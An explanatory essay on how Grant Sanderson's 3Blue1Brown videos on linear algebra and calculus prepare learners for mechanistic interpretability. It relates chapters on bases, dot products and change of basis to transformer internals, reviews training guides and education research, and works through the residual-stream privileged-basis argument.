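# 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra and calculus series as mathematical preparation for interpretability

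## What the two series teach, and the parts of a transformer they are meant to explain

*Essence of Linear Algebra* and *Essence of Calculus* are two free series of animated mathematics videos by Grant Sanderson, who runs the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. Each lasts about three hours. Sanderson made them for students of mathematics, science and engineering, and he hardly mentions neural networks in them. They are now a common first assignment for people entering mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A language model represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers and changes them largely by multiplying them by matrices. Linear algebra is the mathematics of these lists and multiplications. Researchers use calculus to work out how much an output would change if one of the numbers changed slightly.

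### Sanderson and his audience

Sanderson studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford. According to his *About* page, he began the videos as a side project near the end of his studies, along with Manim, the animation software he wrote to make them. He then produced lessons for Khan Academy, mostly on multivariable calculus, and has worked mainly on 3Blue1Brown since the end of 2016. In 2021 he wrote advice for other people who explain mathematics online, and two items, "Concrete before abstract" and "Never start with definitions," describe his own series well.

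3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* page lists 16 chapters. Fourteen date from August and September 2016; Sanderson added one on Cramer's rule in 2019 and one on computing eigenvalues in 2021. The run times on the YouTube playlist, 3Blue1Brown's *Essence of linear algebra*, add up to just over three hours. The calculus page, 3Blue1Brown's *Visual introductions to the core ideas of derivatives, integrals, limits and more*, lists 16 written lessons, 15 from April and May 2017 and one from May 2018. There are fewer videos than lessons because the site sometimes splits a video into two lessons, according to the course notes on City Tech OpenLab. The publisher Manning offers both series as free courses, and its *Grant Sanderson* page lists the calculus videos at three hours.

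*Essence of linear algebra preview*, the short Chapter 0 of 3Blue1Brown's series, describes the intended viewer as a student who has learned to multiply matrices and compute determinants in class, but can't explain why matrix multiplication is defined as it is or what an eigenvalue represents. Sanderson compares this to learning the sine function as an infinite polynomial and practicing plugging numbers into it, without understanding how it relates to triangles. He says that numeric understanding lets people carry out calculations, while geometric understanding lets them choose the right tool and interpret the answer. Because computers now do most of the calculating, he focuses the series on geometric understanding, and he says he does not aim to teach the whole subject. He also intends the videos for teachers, who can send students to them for review before a course that assumes fluency.

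Almost everything in the series is shown on a flat plane. In 3Blue1Brown's *Three-dimensional linear transformations*, Sanderson explains that two dimensions are easier to see, and that the core ideas, once learned there, "carry over pretty seamlessly to higher dimensions." This is true of the definitions and the algebra. The rule for adding two vectors, for example, is the same with 2 coordinates as with 768. Visual intuition about perpendicularity is less reliable in higher dimensions. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but a space of several hundred dimensions has room for an enormous number of *nearly* perpendicular ones, which language models appear to exploit.

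### The linear algebra chapters

Chapter 1, 3Blue1Brown's *Vectors, what even are they?*, opens with three views of a *vector*. To a physics student, it is an arrow with a length and a direction. To a computer scientist, it is an ordered list of numbers, such as a house's floor area and price (2,600 square feet, $300,000). To a mathematician, it is anything that one can sensibly add and scale. Sanderson asks viewers to picture an arrow with its tail at the origin, then shows how to add and scale lists as well. For example, (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1), and one third of (12, 9) is (4, 3). Interpretability depends on switching between the arrow and list views. An *activation* is the list of numbers a network computes at some point for a given input, and researchers reason about it as if it were an arrow.

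The next chapter, *Linear combinations, span, and basis vectors* (Sanderson, Bruns and colleagues, 2016), treats the pair (3, −2) as 3 times the unit vector pointing right plus −2 times the unit vector pointing up. A sum of scaled vectors like this is a *linear combination*, and the *span* of some vectors is the set of all their linear combinations. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on one line, so their span is only that line, while (1, 2) and (3, −1) together span the whole plane. Vectors are linearly independent if each one adds a dimension to the span. A *basis* is an independent set that spans the space, so every vector can be written as a linear combination of the basis vectors in exactly one way. The right-pointing and up-pointing unit vectors form one basis of the plane. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) form another, in which the same arrow (3, −2) has the coordinates (0.5, 2.5), because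 0.5 × (1, 1) + 2.5 × (1, −1) = (3, −2).

Sanderson later describes Chapter 3 as perhaps the most important video of the series. Its subject is the *linear map*, which he calls a linear transformation. This is a function from vectors to vectors that keeps grid lines parallel and evenly spaced and leaves the origin in place. Equivalently, in algebraic terms, L(v + w) = L(v) + L(w) and L(sv) = sL(v) for any number s. Where a linear map sends the basis vectors therefore determines where it sends every other vector. *Linear transformations and matrices* (Sanderson, Bruns and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the right-pointing unit vector lands on (1, −2) and the up-pointing one on (3, 0). The vector (−1, 2) must then land on −1 × (1, −2) + 2 × (3, 0) = (5, 2). A matrix records where the basis vectors land, one per column, and multiplying it by a vector means computing this kind of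 sum.

If matrices are maps, multiplying two matrices means applying one map after the other, reading from right to left. 3Blue1Brown's *Matrix multiplication as composition* combines a quarter turn counterclockwise with a shear that moves (0, 1) to (1, 1). Turning first gives a matrix with columns (1, 1) and (−1, 0), while shearing first gives columns (0, 1) and (−1, 1), so the order matters. The same picture proves that grouping does not matter, since (AB)C and A(BC) both mean "do C, then B, then A". Sanderson recalls a homework problem that asked him to prove this with numbers, and calls that method horrible and unenlightening.

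After a brief look at three dimensions, the series turns in Chapter 6 to the determinant, the factor by which a map scales areas. Chapter 7, 3Blue1Brown's *Inverse matrices, column space, and null space*, covers maps that flatten space. The matrix with columns (1, 2) and (2, 4) sends the whole plane onto the line through (1, 2). That line is the matrix's column space, the set of all possible outputs, and its dimension, 1, is the rank. The null space is the set of inputs that land on zero. It contains (2, −1), since 2 × (1, 2) − 1 × (2, 4) = (0, 0). The matrix has no inverse, because many inputs share each output. Sanderson says at the start that he won't cover how to compute any of this, and gives viewers the search terms "Gaussian elimination" and "row echelon form" instead. Chapter 8 extends matrices to maps between spaces of different dimension, such as the one that turns a solid object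 into its flat shadow.

Chapter 9 introduces the *dot product*, which most courses teach in the first week. To compute it, one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Geometrically, it is the length of one vector's perpendicular shadow on the other, times the length of the other, with a minus sign if the shadow points backwards. Here (3, 4) has length 5, so the shadow of (1, 2) on it has length 2.2. Sanderson waits until Chapter 9 because he uses linear maps whose output is a single number to explain why these two procedures agree. *Dot products and duality* (Sanderson, Bruns and Schloss, 2016) gives the example of a map that sends the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 2 and −1. It therefore sends (3, 2) to 3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 4, which is the dot product of (3, 2) with (2, −1). Every linear map from vectors to numbers is the dot product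 with some vector, a correspondence called duality. This may be the most useful chapter in the series for interpretability, because researchers routinely use such maps to read information out of a network.

The next two chapters cover the cross product, and Chapter 12 covers Cramer's rule, a formula for solving systems of equations. Chapter 13, *Change of basis*, returns to the idea that coordinates are a choice. A fictional friend, Jennifer, uses different basis vectors, so she writes down different numbers for the same arrow. The matrix A, whose columns are her basis vectors written in the viewer's coordinates, translates her numbers into the viewer's, and its inverse A⁻¹ translates back. A map with matrix M in the viewer's coordinates has the matrix A⁻¹MA in hers, which translates her numbers into the viewer's, applies the map, and translates the result back. "Space itself has no intrinsic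 grid," Sanderson remarks. Whether that is true of the space inside a trained network is a substantive question. Chapters 14 and 15 cover eigenvectors, the vectors that stay on their own line when a map stretches or shrinks them, and eigenvalues, the factors by which it does so. The shear from Chapter 4 leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so (1, 0) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.

The vector space axioms appear only in Chapter 16, 3Blue1Brown's *Abstract vector spaces*. One can add and scale functions, so they are vectors too, and taking a derivative is a linear map on them. Sanderson writes this map as a matrix, using the powers 1, x, x², x³ as the basis. The polynomial x³ + 5x² + 4x + 5 has coordinates (5, 4, 5, 1), and the matrix turns these into (4, 10, 3, 0), the coordinates of its derivative, 3x² + 10x + 4. He then presents the eight axioms as a checklist mathematicians can use to decide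 whether the tools of linear algebra apply to a new kind of object.

He closes by saying that the viewer now has "a solid foundation in the underlying intuitions of linear algebra," and that those who have also worked through the practice problems are well on their way to learning the full topic. He therefore distinguishes this foundation from knowing the subject, and treats exercises as a step between the two.

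### The calculus lessons

The second series is meant to make viewers feel that they "could have invented calculus" themselves. Sanderson and Bruns (2017), in *The Essence of Calculus*, start with the area of a circle of radius 1. They cut it into concentric rings of thickness dr and straighten each ring into something close to a rectangle, 2πr long and dr wide. With dr = 0.1 the areas of the rectangles add up to 0.9π, and with dr = 0.01 they add up to 0.99π. As the rings get thinner, the sum approaches π, which is also the area of the triangle under the graph of 2πr. Adding up many small pieces in this way is called integration.

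A similar experiment introduces the *derivative*. Let A(x) be the area under the curve x² from 0 to x. Nudging x from 3 to 3.001 adds a sliver about 9 high and 0.001 wide, and the ratio of the change in area to the nudge is 9.003. As the nudge shrinks, the ratio approaches 9, which is the derivative of A at 3. Sanderson and Bruns loosely describe the derivative as measuring a function's sensitivity to small changes in its input. They also insist that dx stands for an actual small number such as 0.001. Many teachers call it "infinitely small", which Sanderson and Bruns think risks making no sense. Their reading suits interpretability, where researchers change an activation by a finite amount and compare the result with the prediction from the derivative.

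The remaining lessons use pictures to derive the standard derivative rules, including the chain rule for one function inside another. They go on to limits, the link between integrals and derivatives, and Taylor series, which approximate a function near one point by a polynomial. The last lesson pictures a derivative as the factor by which a function locally stretches or squeezes the number line. Nearly all of this concerns functions that take one number and return one number.

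### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position in a text it predicts the next one. The first step, the embedding, looks up a vector for each token in a large table. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the field much of its vocabulary for what happens next. Its central term is the *residual stream*, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use for experiments, this vector has 768 coordinates.

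Layers are of two kinds, which usually alternate. An attention layer contains several *attention heads*, which move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, applies a linear map to the vector at each of those positions, and adds the weighted average of the results to the stream. An *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as replacing negative values with zero), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

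*The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (adityaiyer7, 2026) explains that each attention head and each neuron in an MLP layer adds its own term to one running sum. Suppose a toy model has two coordinates. The embedding gives (1, 0), one head adds (0, 2), and an MLP layer adds (1, −1), for a final vector of (2, 1). If the unembedding has the row (1, 2) for "Paris" and the row (2, −1) for "Rome", the logits are the dot products of these rows with the final vector, which are 4 for "Paris" and 3 for "Rome". "Paris" then has a probability of 73% if these are the only two tokens. Because the dot product is linear, the logit of 4 splits into 1 from the embedding, 4 from the head, which is responsible for "Paris" winning, and −1 from the MLP layer.

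Real models rescale the vector before each layer and before the unembedding, and this rescaling is not linear. The attention weights and the function inside the MLP layer are not linear either. A transformer is a chain of linear maps with nonlinear steps in between, so the linear algebra series describes many of its parts exactly but the whole model only approximately.

### Features as directions

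The vocabulary above describes how a model stores vectors, but not what the vectors mean. The usual working answer is the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a *feature* (a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French") corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength corresponds to how far the activation lies along that direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the term's popularity to a formulation that Nelson Elhage and others published in 2022. In the version that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) adopts, an activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Let the direction for "French" be (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for "formal" be (0.8, −0.6). A text with French at strength 5 and formality at strength 1 then has the activation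 (3.8, 3.4), and the dot product of that with (0.6, 0.8) is 5. The dot product recovers the strength exactly only because the two directions are at right angles. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features approximately fit this description, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all do. The evidence that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) collects, such as the success of simple linear read-outs across many models and concepts, supports the weak form. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers also use the hypothesis's name differently. Some mean only that features lie along one-dimensional directions, while others also require that representations add and scale according to the two conditions in Chapter 3.

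If the hypothesis holds even roughly, several of Sanderson's chapters correspond to what interpretability researchers do. One of their tools is the *probe*, a vector of weights, trained on examples, whose dot product with an activation estimates whether a feature is present. Another is *attribution*, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an output, often from derivatives. Some chapters have no such counterpart. For example, the cross product, as Sanderson teaches it, exists only in three dimensions.

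| Chapter | Use in interpretability |
|---|---|
| Linear combinations, span, and basis vectors | Writing an activation as a sum of feature directions |
| Linear transformations and matrices | Reading a weight matrix by what it does to particular directions |
| Matrix multiplication as composition | Working out the joint effect of the matrices in an attention head, or of one head feeding another |
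| Inverse matrices, column space, and null space | Finding which directions a head can write to and which it ignores |
| Dot products and duality | Probes, and the logit of a single token |
| Change of basis | Deciding whether single coordinates of the residual stream mean anything |
| The paradox of the derivative; the chain rule | Attribution: predicting how an output responds to a small change in an activation |

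## Why training guides recommend these videos, and what videos can teach

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Neel Nanda and Jess Smith, recommends Sanderson's videos in a single line. For linear algebra, it suggests "3Blue1Brown or Linear Algebra Done Right," the second of which is a university textbook. The guide is for people who want to enter the field and don't know how much they need to learn first. Nanda has led interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

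### The goals and reasons in Nanda and Smith's guide

Nanda and Smith set four core goals in linear algebra. Readers should understand what a basis is, how to change from one basis to another, and that a matrix is a linear map between vector spaces. They should also understand that a vector space is a geometric object that need not have a *canonical* basis, meaning one determined by the space itself. The last point is hard to appreciate in the ordinary plane, where (1, 0) and (0, 1) look like the natural choice. The triples of numbers that add up to zero also form a plane, but one with no obvious basis. In that plane, the vector (2, 1, −3) has coordinates (2, 3) in the basis (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1), and coordinates (2, 1) in the equally good basis (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1).

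Sanderson covers all four goals in Chapters 2, 3 and 13, which take a little over half an hour at the series' average chapter length. Nanda and Smith list eigenvectors, orthogonal matrices and the singular value decomposition (SVD) as a bonus. Sanderson's series has two chapters on eigenvectors but none on the SVD. For calculus, the guide lists gradients, the chain rule and backpropagation, the procedure that computes how a network's error changes with each of its weights. Nanda and Smith describe backpropagation as simply the chain rule for functions of many variables. They don't recommend a calculus course, so their endorsement of 3Blue1Brown covers only linear algebra.

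Nanda and Smith keep the list short because they think newcomers are too easily put off. People who want to change fields have limited time and energy, and the two believe that such people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required." They also think people learn faster by working with research ideas than by collecting every useful skill first. To test their readiness, readers write a working version of GPT-2, without copying and pasting, in a notebook that checks their code. Nanda and Smith say that anyone who can do this basically understands the transformer. In a note at the top of their guide, they now recommend another guide, *Concrete Steps for Getting Started in Mechanistic Interpretability*, as a better starting point.

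Nanda and Smith base this advice on experience and give no data on how their readers fared. Their advice also supports short preparation more than video, since a learner could read a few textbook chapters in an afternoon. The better argument for Sanderson is that he has the same goals. *Linear Algebra Intuition For Machine Learning* (Chitrakar, 2026) shows why these goals matter to a student. As an undergraduate, Chitrakar memorized that a matrix is invertible exactly when its determinant is not zero, but realized only while watching the series that this had never meant anything. Chitrakar calls the series a "must watch", but adds that it won't settle a viewer's questions and that intuition and rigor are both necessary.

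### *Linear Algebra Done Right*

Nanda and Smith offer Sheldon Axler's proof-based textbook as the alternative. It was first published in 1995, is now free online, and is meant for students taking a second course in linear algebra. Axler starts with the definition of a vector space, which Sanderson leaves until Chapter 16, and leaves determinants, which Sanderson covers in Chapter 6, until the end. He also covers duality, inner products and the SVD in full, and sets exercises throughout. Most readers need months to work through the book, compared with three hours for the videos.

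In return, readers learn why a fact holds in every dimension. Take the claim that any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent. An animation makes this look obvious, because two arrows that point in different directions already reach every point, so a third adds nothing. A proof replaces the picture with a series of swaps:

1. Start with (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span the plane, and bring in u = (1, 1). Since (1, 0) = u − (0, 1), the vectors u and (0, 1) span the plane without (1, 0).
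2. Bring in v = (1, −1). Since (0, 1) = 0.5u − 0.5v, the vectors u and v span the plane without (0, 1).
3. Any third vector is therefore a combination of u and v. For example, (3, −2) = 0.5u + 2.5v.

If a swap is impossible, the new vectors were already dependent. The argument works in any number of dimensions. With 768 swaps, it proves that any 769 vectors in a 768-dimensional space are dependent, which nobody can check by looking. Interpretability researchers need this fact because they think language models represent more features than they have dimensions. If so, the directions for these features cannot all be independent.

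The videos are a reasonable starting point for a newcomer who wants to apply known methods. Judging whether a general claim about activations follows from its assumptions requires practice with proofs, and Axler's book is a good place to get it.

### What courses ask of their students

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, is a four-to-five-week course in London on machine learning engineering for AI safety, with one week on transformers and interpretability. For its fifth round, in spring 2025, ARENA asked for "relatively strong maths skills", such as about a year of university-level applied mathematics, though it described its criteria as guidelines. For the ninth round, in fall 2026, it asked for "some knowledge" of linear algebra, calculus and probability. It also promised participants about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises covering some linear algebra,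 PyTorch (a library for building neural networks) and einops (a library for rearranging arrays of numbers). It had promised similar material for the seventh round, which began in January 2026. ARENA didn't name a particular course or video series for the mathematics in either the fifth or the ninth call for applicants.

The softer wording does not mean that ARENA now takes people who know less mathematics. For its eighth round, in summer 2026, ARENA received 571 applications, and 27 people started the course. Of the 26 who finished, 12 held doctorates or were working toward them. The cohort included people from neuroscience and particle physics. A particle physicist has already spent far more than eight hours on linear algebra, so the preparatory material is only a refresher for some participants.

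Courses with other aims need less linear algebra, or different parts of it. MIT's *Week 0*, an optional preparation for a reading group, assigns six chapters from Sanderson's separate series on neural networks, which take about two hours to watch. Afterward, participants should be able to outline how a network learns and describe the basic architecture of a transformer. The organizers consider the videos "fully sufficient" for this and say the group aims at conceptual understanding rather than hands-on expertise. Nanda and Smith, who want readers to do research, also ask for linear algebra and code.

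Illinois Wesleyan University's guide to linear algebra for deep learning students lists *Essence of Linear Algebra* only as an optional supplement. According to the guide, Sanderson's emphasis on geometry suits students who are taking linear algebra as a subject, but matters less for deep learning. It recommends the first four videos and perhaps Chapter 8 to students who want more help. The main readings are two introductory articles and a textbook chapter with code examples, on adding vectors, multiplying matrices and handling larger arrays. This selection omits the chapters on dot products and change of basis, which matter a great deal in interpretability. A person can build an image classifier without the idea that coordinates are a choice, but needs it to judge whether the 300th coordinate of an activation means anything. The Illinois Wesleyan guide doesn't contradict Nanda and Smith's,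 because the two prepare people for different work.

### Teaching linear algebra with pictures

Sanderson assumes that people understand linear algebra better if they can see it. Many university teachers agree. Ghislaine Gueudet examined this belief in her 2000 doctoral thesis, *Rôle du géométrique dans l'enseignement et l'apprentissage de l'algèbre linéaire*, using questionnaires to find out what kinds of geometrical intuition teachers and postgraduate students use. For *Using Geometry to teach and learn Linear Algebra* (2006), she surveyed 31 mathematicians, examined textbooks and interviewed 8 students, according to Kaneko and Takato in *The Effective Use of LATEX Drawing in Linear Algebra*. She concluded that pictures in two and three dimensions are a good model for lists of numbers of any length, but that students cannot learn linear algebra as a mere generalization of geometry.

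Geometric pictures help less with more abstract vector spaces, such as spaces of functions. Gueudet-Chartier wrote in a 2004 paper, *Should we teach linear algebra through geometry?*, which Kaneko and Takato quote, that a geometric model alone "seems insufficient to justify the need for a general theory." Kaneko and Takato add that many of the basic concepts look self-evident in two or three dimensions, so students see no reason to define them carefully. This limit matters less for interpretability than for pure mathematics, because an activation is a list of numbers, the case in which Gueudet-Chartier found pictures helpful. Her evidence comes from questionnaires, interviews and textbooks, so it doesn't measure how much a class that uses pictures learns compared with one that doesn't.

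Kaneko and Takato ran a small test on change of basis, one of Nanda and Smith's core goals, with eight 20-year-olds at a technical college in Japan. The students had recently had about 25 hours of lectures on linear algebra. They were given a linear map of three-dimensional space, and almost all quickly computed its matrix in a more convenient basis. They then had to work out what the map does to space. After half an hour, only two had drawn a suitable figure. Two others had drawn figures that missed part of the structure, and the remaining four could not draw one or kept calculating. The teacher then handed out an accurate drawing without further hints, and within ten minutes all of them understood the map.

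Students can therefore carry out a change of basis correctly without knowing what it means, which is the problem Sanderson describes in his preview. A good picture can help them quickly. But Kaneko and Takato had only eight students and no comparison group, and they were demonstrating their own drawing software. One student also said that the final drawing was useful only because of earlier lessons on the geometry of eigenvectors, and that beginners would find it very difficult.

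Kawazoe (2023), in *Relation between understandings of linear algebra concepts*, obtained a less encouraging result with 38 engineering students in Japan who were retaking linear algebra after failing it. Kawazoe designed four weeks of lessons around geometric images of span, independence and basis. In the hardest problem, students saw four arrows in three-dimensional space, no three of them in the same plane, and had to say whether the arrows were linearly independent. They can't be, because any three of them already span the space. The share of students who answered correctly was 53% before the lessons and 55% after. On an easier drawing, in which three of the four arrows lay in one plane, it rose from 66% to 89%.

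Kawazoe also gave the hard problem in numbers, using the vectors (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1), and 87% got it right. A little trial and error shows that (1, 1, 0) − (1, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 1) = (0, 0, 1), so the fourth vector is a combination of the other three. An earlier study by Kawazoe and a colleague suggests why the drawn version is harder. Only 45% of its 71 first-year students solved that version, and in interviews some said they needed time to imagine three arrows spanning all of space. They pictured a solid shape, such as a box with the arrows as its edges, growing until it filled the space.

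Students who did well on the geometric problems tended to do well on the symbolic ones too, so the pictures did not distract them. But the lessons barely helped with the case where students most needed a better picture. It's hard to say how far this applies to Sanderson's viewers, because Kawazoe had no comparison group, the students had already failed the course once, and the teacher used still drawings and finger gestures where Sanderson uses animation. Kawazoe cites other researchers who reported good results with interactive geometry software. Even so, the four arrows are a small version of the 769 vectors in 768 dimensions, and these students handled the arithmetic far better than the picture.

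### Watching and doing

Another problem with videos is that people who watch a skilled performance may come to believe they could do it themselves. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, studied this in six experiments with 2,225 participants. They first surveyed 500 people about how they learn new skills. Most said they start by watching others (63%) and that watching is the most effective method (72%).

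In the first experiment, 1,003 online participants rated their chances of pulling a tablecloth out from under dishes, from 1 (no chance) to 7 (certain). Those who watched a single showing of a five-second video of the trick rated their chances at 3.1 on average, and those who watched it 20 times rated theirs at 3.9. People who read written instructions for a minute were not significantly more confident than people who read them for five seconds. Three further experiments compared predictions with real attempts. In the darts experiment, one group made predictions and another threw, while in the other two the same people did both.

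| Task | Predicted score, 1 viewing | Predicted score, 20 viewings | Actual score, 1 viewing | Actual score, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart throw (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk, as rated by others (1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game with reversed controls (0 to 100%) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

Repeated viewing raised people's expectations of their performance in all three tasks but did not significantly change their performance in any of them. Kardas and O'Brien think this is because viewers learn which steps to take but not how the steps feel. In their last experiment, people watched someone juggle, and those who then held the pins became more modest about how much they had improved.

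These are physical skills, and the participants watched one short clip over and over, whereas Sanderson explains why each step works. A viewer can also learn what a basis is without acquiring any skill. But a similar illusion seems possible in mathematics. In the video on change of basis, Sanderson always chooses correctly between the matrix A and its inverse A⁻¹, so viewers don't find out whether they could do the same until they try a problem themselves.

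*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence from a more mathematical subject. It reports a randomized experiment with 149 students in introductory mechanics courses at Harvard. Each student attended one class on static equilibrium and one on fluids. One of these classes was a polished lecture, in which the instructor solved sample problems while the students filled in the answers on a handout. In the other, the students first tried the problems in small groups and then saw the same solutions. Both methods used the same slides and handouts. Two instructors swapped methods between the topics, so that a better teacher or an easier topic could not explain the result.

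After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active classes than after the lectures. If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average student from an active class ahead of about two thirds of those who heard the lecture. Yet students rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active classes. Deslauriers and colleagues say this is partly because students take struggling with a problem as a sign that they are learning badly, while a fluent lecture makes them feel they understand. The researchers warn that "a superstar lecturer" could make students feel so good about their learning that they would choose lectures over better methods.

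Sanderson is clearly a superstar lecturer, so the warning applies to him. Viewers' praise for the series, including Chitrakar's, is weak evidence of what they can do after watching it. The experiment doesn't show that lectures are useless, though, because it compared two ways of spending the same class time with an instructor in the room. A person studying alone at home may be choosing between a good video and a textbook they won't finish.

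Other studies give mixed evidence on how common the mismatch is. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. This fits the Harvard result, though it is an association in survey data. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized crossover trial, students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They had completed a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, and the researchers suggest that advanced students may be better judges of their own learning. Many people who retrain for interpretability are at least as advanced, so the illusion may be weaker for them than for undergraduates.

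### Evidence from people in training

No published study appears to have tested *Essence of Linear Algebra* on people training for interpretability research. The closest figures come from ARENA's surveys of the 26 participants in its eighth round, who rated their skills out of 10 at the start and end of the course. Their average rating for interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.4 in ARENA's summary, or to 6.3 in its more detailed results. Their confidence rose from 4.3 to 7.9 for identifying circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular task inside a model, and from 6.6 to 9.2 for building a one-layer transformer from scratch.

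This evidence does not isolate the effect of the videos. ARENA had no control group, and its participants spent weeks writing code in pairs, with lectures and teaching assistants to help them. It does not report who had watched the videos beforehand, and it published no separate rating for linear algebra. Participants also rated themselves. When ARENA asked them at the end of the course how accurate their first ratings had been, most thought they were about right, a significant minority said they were too low, and two said they were too high.

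Participants estimated that learning the interpretability week's material alone would have taken them 2.4 weeks on average. Even with help, some got only about halfway through it. The group was highly selected and included many doctoral students, yet one participant thanked the teaching assistants for "their patience to go over the math parts again and again."

Any training program with enough participants could easily run a proper test of the series. It would randomly assign trainees to the videos alone, the videos with problems, or textbook chapters that take the same amount of time. A week later, all the trainees would attempt the same unfamiliar task, such as working out from a matrix which inputs it sends to zero.

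Until someone runs it, there are only informal observations of where trainees get stuck. MATS (formerly SERI MATS), a mentoring program for AI safety researchers, once included a week of experiments in which trainees worked with a classifier for handwritten digits and with the eigenvectors of a matrix of second derivatives. Trainees found some parts of the week difficult, and the instructor later drew on their confusions in a series of lectures on applied linear algebra. The instructor also suggested that anyone who had trouble following the code write down every variable's shape before running it, such as a single number, a list of 40,000 numbers or a 100 by 1,000 table, and then check their answers.

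Checking array shapes catches many errors, but not all. Nanda and Smith warn that newcomers to PyTorch make most of their serious mistakes when they rearrange and multiply arrays. One likely source of confusion is that Sanderson writes a vector as a column with the matrix to its left, while programs often store an activation as a row and put the matrix to its right. For example, the map that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0) sends (3, 2) to 3 × (1, 1) + 2 × (−1, 0) = (1, 3). Its matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 0). If a programmer multiplies the row (3, 2) by this matrix on its right, the result is 3 × (1, −1) + 2 × (1, 0) = (5, −3). Both answers have two coordinates, so the program runs without an error message. To get (1, 3), the programmer has to swap the matrix's rows and columns first.

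## Basis: do the coordinates of the residual stream mean anything?

In 3Blue1Brown's lesson on change of basis, Sanderson remarks that space has no grid of its own. Elhage and colleagues made a similar point about transformers in 2021, when they argued that the residual stream has no *privileged basis*. A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or the training makes special, so that single coordinates may carry meaning. If the residual stream has none, there is no more reason to study the 300th number in one of its vectors than the vector's component along any other direction.

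### The rotation argument

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Every layer reads from the residual stream through a linear map.
2. Every layer writes to the stream by adding the output of a linear map.
3. Nothing else changes the stream along the way.

If all three hold, we can rotate every vector in the stream, rotate the weights to match, and get the same outputs, so we can't use the model's behavior to single out one set of axes.

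Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds x = (3, 1). A layer reads it by taking its dot product with a *reading vector*, w = (1, 2). The reading is 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. A quarter turn counterclockwise sends (a, b) to (−b, a), so x becomes (−1, 3) and w becomes (−2, 1). The reading is still (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 5. Writing works the same way. If the layer adds (0, 2) to the original stream, the result is (3, 3), and the reading is 9. After the turn, the layer adds (−2, 0) instead, so the result is (−3, 3), and the reading is again 9.

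*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general version. A layer computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where W_in reads from the stream, σ is the nonlinear step, and W_out writes the result back. Let Q be an *orthogonal matrix*, which rotates or reflects space and so keeps all lengths and angles. Its transpose Qᵀ (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped) undoes it. If we replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ, and W_out with Q W_out, then Qᵀ and Q cancel before the nonlinear step, and σ receives the same numbers as before. The new layer therefore computes Q W_out σ(W_in Qᵀ Q x) = Q F(x), which is the old output transformed by Q. Multiplying the unembedding matrix on the right by Qᵀ undoes this transformation, so the logits don't change.

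### Neurons and normalization

The numbers inside an MLP layer behave differently because σ acts on each of them separately. Take ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying ReLU to (3, 1) and then rotating by a quarter turn gives (−1, 3), but rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 3). Because the order matters, we can't rotate the neurons' activations and compensate by changing the neighboring weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore count MLP activations among the vectors with a privileged basis, along with tokens and attention patterns. But a privileged basis doesn't guarantee that people can interpret each axis. They found most MLP neurons hard to interpret, and one likely reason is that several features share a neuron.

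The third premise is not quite true of real models, which normalize the stream before each layer uses it. GPT-2 uses *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the average of the coordinates from each one, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned *gain*, and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use *RMSNorm*, which skips the subtraction. It divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average squared coordinate, and then applies the gains.

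The division can come before or after a rotation without changing the result. The root mean square of (7, 1) is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the division gives (1.4, 0.2), and a quarter turn makes this (−0.2, 1.4). Turning first gives (−1, 7), whose root mean square is also 5, so the division gives (−0.2, 1.4) again. The order doesn't matter because a rotation, unlike a stretch, preserves length.

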